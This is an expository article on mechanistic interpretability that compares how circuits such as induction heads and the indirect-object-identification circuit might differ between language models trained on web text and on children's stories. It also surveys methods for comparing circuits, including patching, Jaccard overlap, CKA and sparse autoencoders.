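# Comparing the circuits of language models trained on different text

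## Circuits, training text and the question of convergence

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these estimates in terms of the network's internal parts. Its main unit of explanation is the circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text or choosing the right name. Researchers usually find a circuit in one model, which doesn't show that other models contain it too. This is least clear for models trained on very different text, such as one trained on web pages and another on simple children's stories.

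In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that many circuit studies used only toy or small models. If circuits recur from model to model, those findings carry over to models nobody has examined. Otherwise, researchers will have to analyse each model separately, task by task.

### From text to prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "dog" and "s". During training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights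 to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over the whole body of training text, the corpus. Because the procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce prediction error on that corpus, it is reasonable to suspect that a different corpus would produce different circuits.

The models at issue here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process through the residual stream, the running vector at each text position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then transforms the vector at each position separately and moves nothing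 between positions. In symbols,

$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP layer adds. Because layers only ever add, whatever an early head writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position up to and including that one. The more closely a position's key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The head then copies a mixture of the value vectors, weighted by attention, to the current position. Where a head attends is separate from what it copies, so each can be studied alone.

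After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. "Promoting" a token means raising its logit.

### What counts as a circuit

A model can be drawn as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out an identifiable task. Definitions differ on what the nodes are. The essay *Zoom In* (Chris Olah and colleagues, 2020) builds circuits from features, which are recognisable properties of the input that the network encodes, and the weighted connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses attention heads, neurons and other components that one can study or remove separately. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the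 Inside* (2026), allows either.

The component version is easier to use for comparing models because heads are labelled by position. Head 9.6, for example, is a particular head in a model's layer 9. But two models can contain heads that do exactly the same job in different layers, so a comparison must also describe each component's role, meaning what it does in the circuit regardless of where it sits.

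### The induction head

The best-known circuit in language models is also one of the simplest. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers that had attention heads and no MLP layers. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, it promotes B. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text whose tokens run "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the right next token is "urs". It takes two heads, in different layers:

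1. At the position of "urs", a previous-token head attends one step back, to "D". It writes into the residual stream at "urs" a record that the preceding token was "D".
2. At the final "D", a head in a later layer, the induction head proper, computes a query that amounts to "a position whose preceding token was D".
3. The key at "urs" matches, because the head computes that key from a residual stream that now includes the record from step 1. Attention therefore goes to "urs" and not to the earlier "D".
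4. The induction head copies "urs" to the current position and raises its logit.

The circuit depends on the shift in steps 1 and 3. Without the previous-token head, the induction head could find the earlier "D" but could not attend to the token after it. The previous-token head must also write its output before the induction head reads it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that one-layer models therefore have no induction heads. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the heads did something cruder, copying earlier tokens into places where the statistics of the training text made them plausible.

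An induction head needs no such statistics. It works on random tokens, provided the sequence repeats, and Olsson and colleagues define it by that behaviour. This makes it a strong candidate for a circuit that any sufficiently repetitive corpus would produce. The mechanism could still differ between models. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, by arithmetic on positions, which is available to models that store position information in the residual stream. A test of behaviour alone would not distinguish the two mechanisms.

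### Web pages and children's stories

"Web text" is a loose label for several corpora. OpenWebText is a public replication of the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 models. According to *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020), it consists of pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. C4 is an English extract from Common Crawl, a public archive of website crawls. According to *Beyond Scale* (2023), C4's makers removed duplicates and used rules of thumb to filter out boilerplate and gibberish. The Pile, which Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe in *The Pile* (2021), combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents, chat logs and the emails of the Enron corporation. Only about 28% of it, by their weighting, comes from general web scrapes.

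Training text is messy even after cleaning. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found ten question marks in a row about nine million times in C4. In the Pile, the most common ten-token sequence is a row of dashes, and more than 60% of the documents are duplicates, mostly because its makers deliberately included some sources several times. Models learn this material too. Elhage and colleagues found fragments of the typesetting language LaTeX and HTML escape codes among the patterns they read off the attention heads of one-layer models.

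For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short stories in words that a typical 3- to 4-year-old understands. Without further constraints, the models wrote much the same story repeatedly, so each prompt required a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words (one sample prompt has "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient") and often a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending. The dataset contains about two million stories, according to *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), and is tiny compared with the web corpora. The token counts for the first three corpora below come from Elazar and colleagues; the TinyStories length is the number of stories multiplied by their average length of 175 words.

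| Corpus | Contents | Documents | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | web pages popular on Reddit | 8.0 million | 7.8 billion tokens |
| C4 | filtered English web crawl | 365 million | 154 billion tokens |
| The Pile | 22 sources, from web pages to patents | 211 million | 286 billion tokens |
| TinyStories | synthetic children's stories | about 2 million | about 0.35 billion words |

TinyStories differs from web text because it is narrow, not because it is clean. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, report that 59% of its stories contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also reports stray symbols, words no small child would know, and a training set in which about 15% of samples are duplicates.

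### The same name by different routes

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a model trained on web text with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because it compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored the same model on the expected next token and got 79.7%.

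The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. Some of them, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already occurred. A second group uses that signal to steer attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, copies the name that remains.

Story models can keep track of names too. Eldan and Li tried a prompt in which Alice and Jack meet a girl who introduces herself as Jane and asks their names. A four-layer story model with 33 million parameters had Alice reply, "I'm Alice and this is Jack." GPT2-XL, a web-text model with 1.5 billion parameters, had Jane answer her own question with "Jack and Kate". This is only one prompt, and it is not the IOI task. *Self-Ablating Transformers* suggests, without showing it, that TinyStories should be able to support simple circuits such as IOI.

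A web-text model and a story model could both finish the sentence with "Mary" but compute it differently. One could discard whichever name has occurred twice, as GPT-2 small does, while the other could avoid the most recent name. Both rules produce "Mary" here, so the output doesn't show which one a model uses, and one has to look inside. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) recently asked whether two models of computer code that learn independently, from different data, come to represent the same thing in the same way. No published study appears to have traced one task's circuit in both a web-text model and a story model and compared the two component by component, so the evidence has to come from related comparisons.

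### What else changes with the text

Such a study is difficult because two existing models almost never differ only in their training text. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads, while TinyStories-33M, the story model from the Alice and Jack example, has 48, in four layers. The story model also uses a different architecture, GPT-Neo, with an attention window of 256 tokens. The "33M" in its name cannot be compared directly with GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters because, as Finke and colleagues point out, it leaves out the embedding table. Including the table brings the total to 68 million.

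A model can have too few layers to contain a particular circuit. In GPT-2 small, one route to predicting "Mary" runs from previous-token heads to induction heads, then to the heads that steer attention away from "John", and finally to the name movers. Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so the chain needs at least four layers. Eldan and Li also trained story models with one and two layers, which could not contain that chain whatever their training text.

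Matching the sizes does not quite solve this. When Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade story completions for consistency, a story model with the same width as GPT-2 small but a third of its layers scored 9.01 out of 10, while GPT-2 small scored 4.32. The test favored the story model because it used the kind of text that model was trained on. Still, two models of the same size will tend to differ in skill at any task that comes up in children's stories, so matching their skill will tend to require different sizes.

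Differences in tokenizer are easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues used only names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If a tokenizer splits names, the model needs extra circuitry to reassemble them, which an observer could easily attribute to the training text. Finke and colleagues gave their own story models a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, compared with GPT-2's 50,257. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer. Even then, they had to choose whether to hold the number of tokens or the amount of text fixed, because 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another.

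Circuits take time to form, so a circuit that seems to be missing from one model may form with more training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, induction heads appeared in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A single pass through TinyStories provides far fewer tokens, though simpler text might well change when they form.

The last factor is the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and usually the order in which it receives the text. A refit is the same architecture trained again on the same corpus from another seed. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared five refits of GPT-2 small, all trained on OpenWebText with the same recipe, with OpenAI's original. At the paper's stricter threshold, the smallest set sufficient for IOI contained two or three heads in the refits and four in the original. A difference of one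 head between a web-text model and a story model would therefore be weak evidence that the text had an effect. To count as an effect of the text, a difference has to be larger than the differences between refits.

Researchers can isolate the effect of training text by training pairs of models that differ only in that text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) does this with small models trained on either BabyLM 2026, a corpus meant to approximate the language children encounter, or encyclopedia text from Britannica. With the number of training words and the random seeds matched, the BabyLM models won all 20 comparisons on a grammar test. The Britannica models were mostly better at keeping track of entities, though BabyLM led by 1.28 points in one comparison, a gap in line with how much that result varied between seeds. The study measures skills rather than circuits, but a circuit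 comparison could use the same design.

There are three views on whether language models trained on different text learn the same circuits. The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits, so a web-text model and a story model should have matching circuits for any task both can do. The second view is that the two models share an algorithm but implement it with different components, in different numbers and places. The third is that a circuit depends on the particular model and its training, including the random seed, so one shouldn't expect a match in advance.

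## How circuits in two models are compared

To decide between these views, we first need to define what counts as a match. Listing the attention heads in each model's circuit and comparing the lists doesn't work, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Suppose a web-text model uses head 5 in layer 9 to copy names. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping head 5 with head 2, weights included, would leave every prediction unchanged. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes such swaps as permutation symmetries. Which head ends up doing a job depends on the random starting weights, so head 5 in layer 9 of another model may do something unrelated.

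The layer number is more informative than the head number, since a layer can use only the output of earlier layers. But it doesn't transfer directly between models of different depth. A story model with four layers, for example, has no layer 9. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines researchers who find two "noun phrase heads", which attach adjectives to their nouns, in layer 4 of a small model, Pythia-14M. There is no reason to expect the heads with those two numbers to do the same job in another model, even a refit. The looser claim that some heads at about that depth do this job might carry over.

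### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

"The same circuit" can mean three things, each stricter than the last. Two models show the same behaviour on a task if they give the same outputs. They use the same algorithm if they reach those outputs by the same steps, such as ruling out the repeated name and copying the other. They share an implementation if corresponding components carry out those steps in the same way.

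Unusual IOI sentences can distinguish a model that discards repeated names from one that avoids the most recent name. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% without the insertion. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. A model that avoided the most recent name would still have answered correctly, because "John" still came last. Yet GPT-2 small was right about three times in four, too often for a model that strictly discards every repeated name. Discarding repeated names describes the model's behavior fairly well on standard sentences, but is an incomplete description on others.

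A model can also keep the same algorithm while the heads that implement it change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and have checkpoints saved during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed the same throughout.

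### Trott's five axes of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which parts of two models might correspond. The approach is borrowed from neuroscientists, who want to refer to the same cell type in different brains even though no two brains are alike.

On the functional axis, components correspond if they meet the same functional definition, regardless of layer. A head in layer 9 of one model and a head in layer 3 of another are both name movers if both attend to names and copy them to the output. The developmental axis compares when components appear during training. Tigges and colleagues found, for example, that name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. The positional axis compares components' depth, which can be absolute (always layer 3)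 or relative (always about halfway through the layers).

On the relational axis, components correspond if they connect to other components in the same way, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. On the configurational axis, which concerns geometry, previous-token heads would correspond if their weights fell in the same region of the space of possible weights in every model. This axis is the least explored, and Trott knew of no study that had tested it even for induction heads.

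Two models' circuits can match on one axis but not on another. In Trott's test on refits of Pythia models, previous-token heads matched more closely in when they formed during training than in where they formed in the model.

Trott grants that shared function is the minimum standard for matching circuits across models, and probably the only strictly necessary one. In Trott's view, comparing where heads are and when they formed still adds information, especially if a difference in position or timing goes together with some other difference between the models. It also adds confidence in a match, because two circuits that share a function and a developmental history are more plausibly the same thing than two that share only a function.

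The reply seems right for a question about training text. If a story model formed its name movers after a tenth as many tokens as a web-text model, or fit the whole circuit into fewer layers, that would be an effect of the text worth knowing about, and a purely functional comparison would not show it.

### Finding a circuit by intervention

The standard tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For IOI, the clean prompt can be the usual sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

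1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of each component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patch moves the model back towards "Mary", the component carries information that matters for the answer. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The size of the effect is then

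$\text{effect} = \dfrac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean performance. For example, if the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The division matters when comparing two models because one may produce larger logits than the other.

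Probabilities would be a worse measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two identical components could therefore seem to have very different effects if one of the models already gave the right name a high probability.

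Patching also works in the opposite direction, and the direction affects which components a researcher finds. Copying clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a step that needs two inputs, A and B. Denoising only A has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the step. If either input is enough by itself, noising only one has no effect. A researcher who denoised a web-text model and noised a story model could therefore report two different circuits even if the models were identical.

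The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In the corrupted prompt above, one name still occurs twice. A head that signalled only that some name had occurred twice would give the same output in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. Patching would detect this head if the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead.

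#### Path patching

Patching a whole head changes everything that depends on it, so the result mixes direct and indirect effects. It can also miss important heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads in GPT-2 small with a corrupted prompt of this kind, they found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers.

Wang and colleagues used a more selective method, path patching. It measures the effect of one head on one chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name movers:

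1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original value, except the head under study, which takes its value from the other version. Let the MLP layers recompute, and save the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver that saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

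The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the effect cannot pass through them on its way to the receiver. Researchers can therefore draw the edges of a circuit as well as its nodes.

#### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a value from a matched prompt. The crudest version sets the output to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the component's average output, so Wang and colleagues replaced each output with its mean over a set of reference sentences.

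They took those means from sentences with three different names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a mean over IOI sentences would still indicate that a name was repeated. Using sentences with three different names removes that information and keeps the grammar.

Ablation is also the main way to test a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This measure, called faithfulness, can be written as $F(C)/F(M)$, where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone.

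Automated methods use this ratio as the target when searching for circuits. Tigges and colleagues estimated the importance of every edge in the model, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of performance. Comparisons should use the same threshold for both models, since reproducing 95% of performance usually takes more components than reproducing 80%.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

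Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output. They used path patching to the logits to find the name movers, then path patching to the name movers' queries to find the heads that control their attention, and continued this way back to the early layers. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, "S" stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Heads | Role |
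|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to pass on the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
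| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers fail |

In this circuit, the induction heads' output points to where "John" first appeared instead of copying a token as usual. A head's role in a given circuit can therefore differ from its usual function. More oddly, the negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

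To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through each head's copying weights and looked at which tokens the result promoted. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. A test like this doesn't depend on a head's number, so researchers can apply it to any model.

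The S-inhibition heads send two signals at once. One carries the identity of the repeated name and the other its position. By inverting each signal separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference was roughly

$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$

where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as identity in GPT-2 small. Another model could have S-inhibition heads that relied mainly on identity, and a list of roles would not show the difference.

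Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating everything else except the MLP layers. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the whole model's 3.56. That is a good result, but the circuit failed a harder test, which checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model has the same effect on both. For the worst sets of heads they found, the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the whole model's original logit difference. Some of what the model does on this task therefore happens outside the 26 heads. The MLP layers also matter, since ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. A comparison that covers only heads could miss a difference between two models' MLP layers.

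### Matching roles

The most direct way to compare two circuits is to assign each head a role using the same tests in both models, then compare the roles. Tigges and colleagues did this for Pythia models of different sizes. They counted a head as a name mover, for example, only if it scored above 10% on the test for that role and ablating it reduced the logit difference.

They then checked whether the roles fitted together in the same way. For each link in the circuit they calculated

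$\text{share} = \dfrac{\text{effect of ablating the proposed heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could affect the receiver}}$

If S-inhibition heads are the main influence on the name movers, their share for that link should be high. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and for the heads that act directly on the output they were above 70%. The circuits differed slightly. For example, only the 160-million-parameter circuit lacked duplicate-token heads. These results are about as close as existing work comes to showing that different models run the same algorithm, although all these models learned from the same text.

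However, roles are coarse, and two heads can pass the same test but have opposite effects on performance. Copy-suppression heads, for example, lower the logits of words that have already appeared. They hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they lower the logit of the right name, but help in the Pythia models, where they lower the logit of the wrong one.

Describing a head by its role can also hide differences within a single model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares IOI sentences in which the right answer is the first name with sentences in which it is the second. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover in both cases, but it carries different signals in each.

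### Jaccard overlap

A number is more convenient than a list of roles. The commonest one is the Jaccard overlap, which divides what two circuits share by everything that appears in either:

$J(A,B) = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two circuits, from 0 for no shared members to 1 for identical sets. The members can be components or the edges between them. Tigges and colleagues used this measure to compare circuits at successive checkpoints of one training run, where head 4.6 is the same head at every checkpoint. For two separately trained models, the score is meaningful only after someone has decided which components correspond.

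Even within one model, it is hard to say what counts as a high overlap. Two sets of 26 heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 overlap by about 0.10 on average. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller version of the IOI circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few marginal ones. This 13-head circuit was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, but the overlap between them is only 13/26, or 0.5, even though both are circuits for the same task in the same model.

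*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found in one model using different versions of the same task, and reports average edge overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. Circuits for entirely different tasks can overlap more than that. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, under one method, the component overlap between any two tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The method found identical circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and a Boolean logic task.

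Part of the contrast comes from the difference between edges and components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that two of the larger models it studied used largely the same components across several rating tasks, but the specific edges overlapped less.

Even the rule for breaking ties between scores can change how much two models' circuits appear to overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten top-ranked heads of the two models overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.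 The overlap between groups of edges was low from the start, and sometimes close to chance.

### Similarity of attention patterns

Bali and colleagues avoid both head numbers and role labels by comparing where heads attend. For a given prompt, a head's attention forms a grid of weights, one for each pair of tokens. Flattening the grid into a long vector allows one to compare two heads by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the patterns are proportional. Averaged over a set of prompts $P$, the similarity of head $i$ in one model and head $j$ in another is

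$s_{ij} = \dfrac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(\operatorname{vec} A_i(p), \operatorname{vec} B_j(p)\big)$

where $A_i(p)$ and $B_j(p)$ are the two grids. The score for head $i$ is its best match, $\max_j s_{ij}$, among the heads in the same layer of the other model. Averaging this over many refits gives what Bali and colleagues call the head's stability. They also ran a version that searched every layer, which a comparison between models of different depth would need.

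The method works only if both models split the text into the same tokens, since the grids won't line up if one model splits "Lily" in two. It also compares only where heads attend, not how they affect the output. Two heads that attend to "Mary" get a high score even if one raises the logit for "Mary" and the other lowers it, as name movers and negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

Even unrelated heads score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token in a text can attend only to itself. This baseline makes up more of the score in short prompts, which may be one reason Bali and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Taking the best match also favours models with more heads, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. Several heads in the first model can have the same best match in the second,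 so a high average score doesn't show that the heads correspond one to one.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each input and a column for each dimension of the first model's activations, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. After subtracting the mean from every column,

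$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \dfrac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula is easier to understand by way of pairs. For each model, one measures how alike its representations of every two inputs are. CKA is high if the pairs that are alike in one model are also alike in the other. The two models can have different widths, and rotating either model's activations or scaling them all up leaves the result unchanged.

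Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers of image-recognition networks learned similar representations from different datasets, while later layers did not. If language models behave the same way, the effects of training text should grow with depth.

CKA alone is a poor guide to circuits. The residual stream holds everything a model has computed about a sentence, and most of that is unrelated to the task. Two models could share an IOI circuit and get a low CKA because they represent the rest of the sentence differently. Two models with different circuits could also get a high CKA, because CKA involves no intervention and so doesn't show which parts of a representation the model uses. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that a score also applies only to the inputs in the sample, unless those inputs are rich enough to determine how similar the models are on other inputs. For example,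 high similarity on children's stories would be weak evidence of high similarity on court opinions.

The choice of measure can change which layers look most similar. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares networks that differ only in their random seed. By an older measure called PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA gave a more sensible result, with the two versions of layer 7 closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10.

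### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as "a name that has already occurred". To match features across two models, one trains an autoencoder on each, runs both models on the same text and correlates the features' activity token by token. If $f_i$ is the activity of a feature in the first model and $g_j$ that of a feature in the second, the best match for $f_i$ has the score

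$m_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}(f_i, g_j)$

Comparing sparse autoencoder features gives finer detail than comparing attention heads, because a single head can carry several kinds of information. But it adds another trained network, the autoencoder, for each model. Bali and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders do not learn canonical concepts even when they reconstruct activations well, so two autoencoders trained on the same model may find different features. Researchers would have to measure that disagreement before attributing differences between two models to their training text.

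Which features match also depends on the text used to compare them. A feature for legal citations would not activate on children's stories, so its activations there would not correlate with those of any feature in the other model. Showing that two matched features belong to matching circuits requires ablating each one in its own model and checking whether the same behaviour gets worse.

### A worked comparison

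The following example uses invented numbers to apply these measures to IOI in four models with the same architecture and tokenizer. Web 1 and Web 2 are refits trained on web text, and Story 1 and Story 2 are refits trained on children's stories.

The first step is to choose the prompts. Each name, place and object must be a single token, as in Wang and colleagues' sentences, so that positions line up. It must also be common in both corpora, since a token that is in the vocabulary but rarely occurs in the stories would put the story models at a disadvantage. "Tom", "Lily", "park" and "ball" are reasonable candidates. Some of the original templates would be unsuitable. For example, one uses the word "commuting", which doesn't belong in a children's story, so a failure on that template would not be evidence about how the model handles names.

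A typical prompt is "Tom and Lily went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". Suppose all four models rank "Lily" above "Tom" at least 97% of the time, so their behaviour matches. Researchers then find a circuit in each model, using the same corrupted prompts, patching direction and faithfulness threshold, and assign roles to the heads by the same tests. The table shows how many heads fill each role. It omits backup heads because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off for that class arbitrarily.

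| Role (invented counts) | Web 1 | Web 2 | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A version of the Jaccard overlap works on such counts. With $a_r$ heads in role $r$ in one model and $b_r$ in the other, it is

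$J_w = \dfrac{\sum_r \min(a_r, b_r)}{\sum_r \max(a_r, b_r)}$

For Web 1 and Story 1, the smaller counts add up to 8 and the larger ones to 13, so their overlap is 8/13, or 0.62. The average over all four pairings of a web model with a story model is also 0.62, which is 0.38 short of full overlap. The difference in training text can't account for all of this shortfall, because models trained on the same text also differ. The two web models overlap by 11/14, or 0.79, and the two story models by 8/9, or 0.89. These same-text pairs average 0.84, so 0.16 of the shortfall arises without any change of text. Only the remaining 0.22 can count as an effect of the text.

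The same reasoning applies to each role a head can play. Web 1 has as many duplicate-token heads as either story model, and Web 2 has fewer, so these counts don't suggest an effect of the training text. The negative name mover is a better candidate for such an effect, because both web models have one and neither story model does.

The other measures can be set against refits in the same way:

| Measure (invented values) | Refits on one corpus | Web against story | Gap |
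|---|---|---|---|
| Role overlap | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Best-match attention similarity of name movers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| CKA of the residual stream | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

On these figures, the web and story models have different numbers of heads in each role, but their name movers attend to much the same places. The low CKA might reflect a difference between the circuits, or only that models trained on stories represent parks and balls differently. Patching would be needed to tell which. If the S-inhibition heads also turned out to send the same mix of position and identity signals, the best description would be a shared algorithm with a somewhat different implementation.

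Four models are too few to establish even this. There are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so the true division will show the largest gap one time in three by chance. With five models trained on each corpus, there are 126 ways to divide them into two equal groups, so this would happen by chance only one time in 126. Repetition can make even a small gap informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found from similar inputs with circuits found from dissimilar ones in Pythia models. For attention heads, the difference in Jaccard overlap was only 0.014 to 0.042, but it was statistically significant in every model.

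## The view that models converge on the same circuits

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, gave the universality hypothesis its usual form: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues offered this as a deliberately speculative claim. They compared their three claims about neural networks with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

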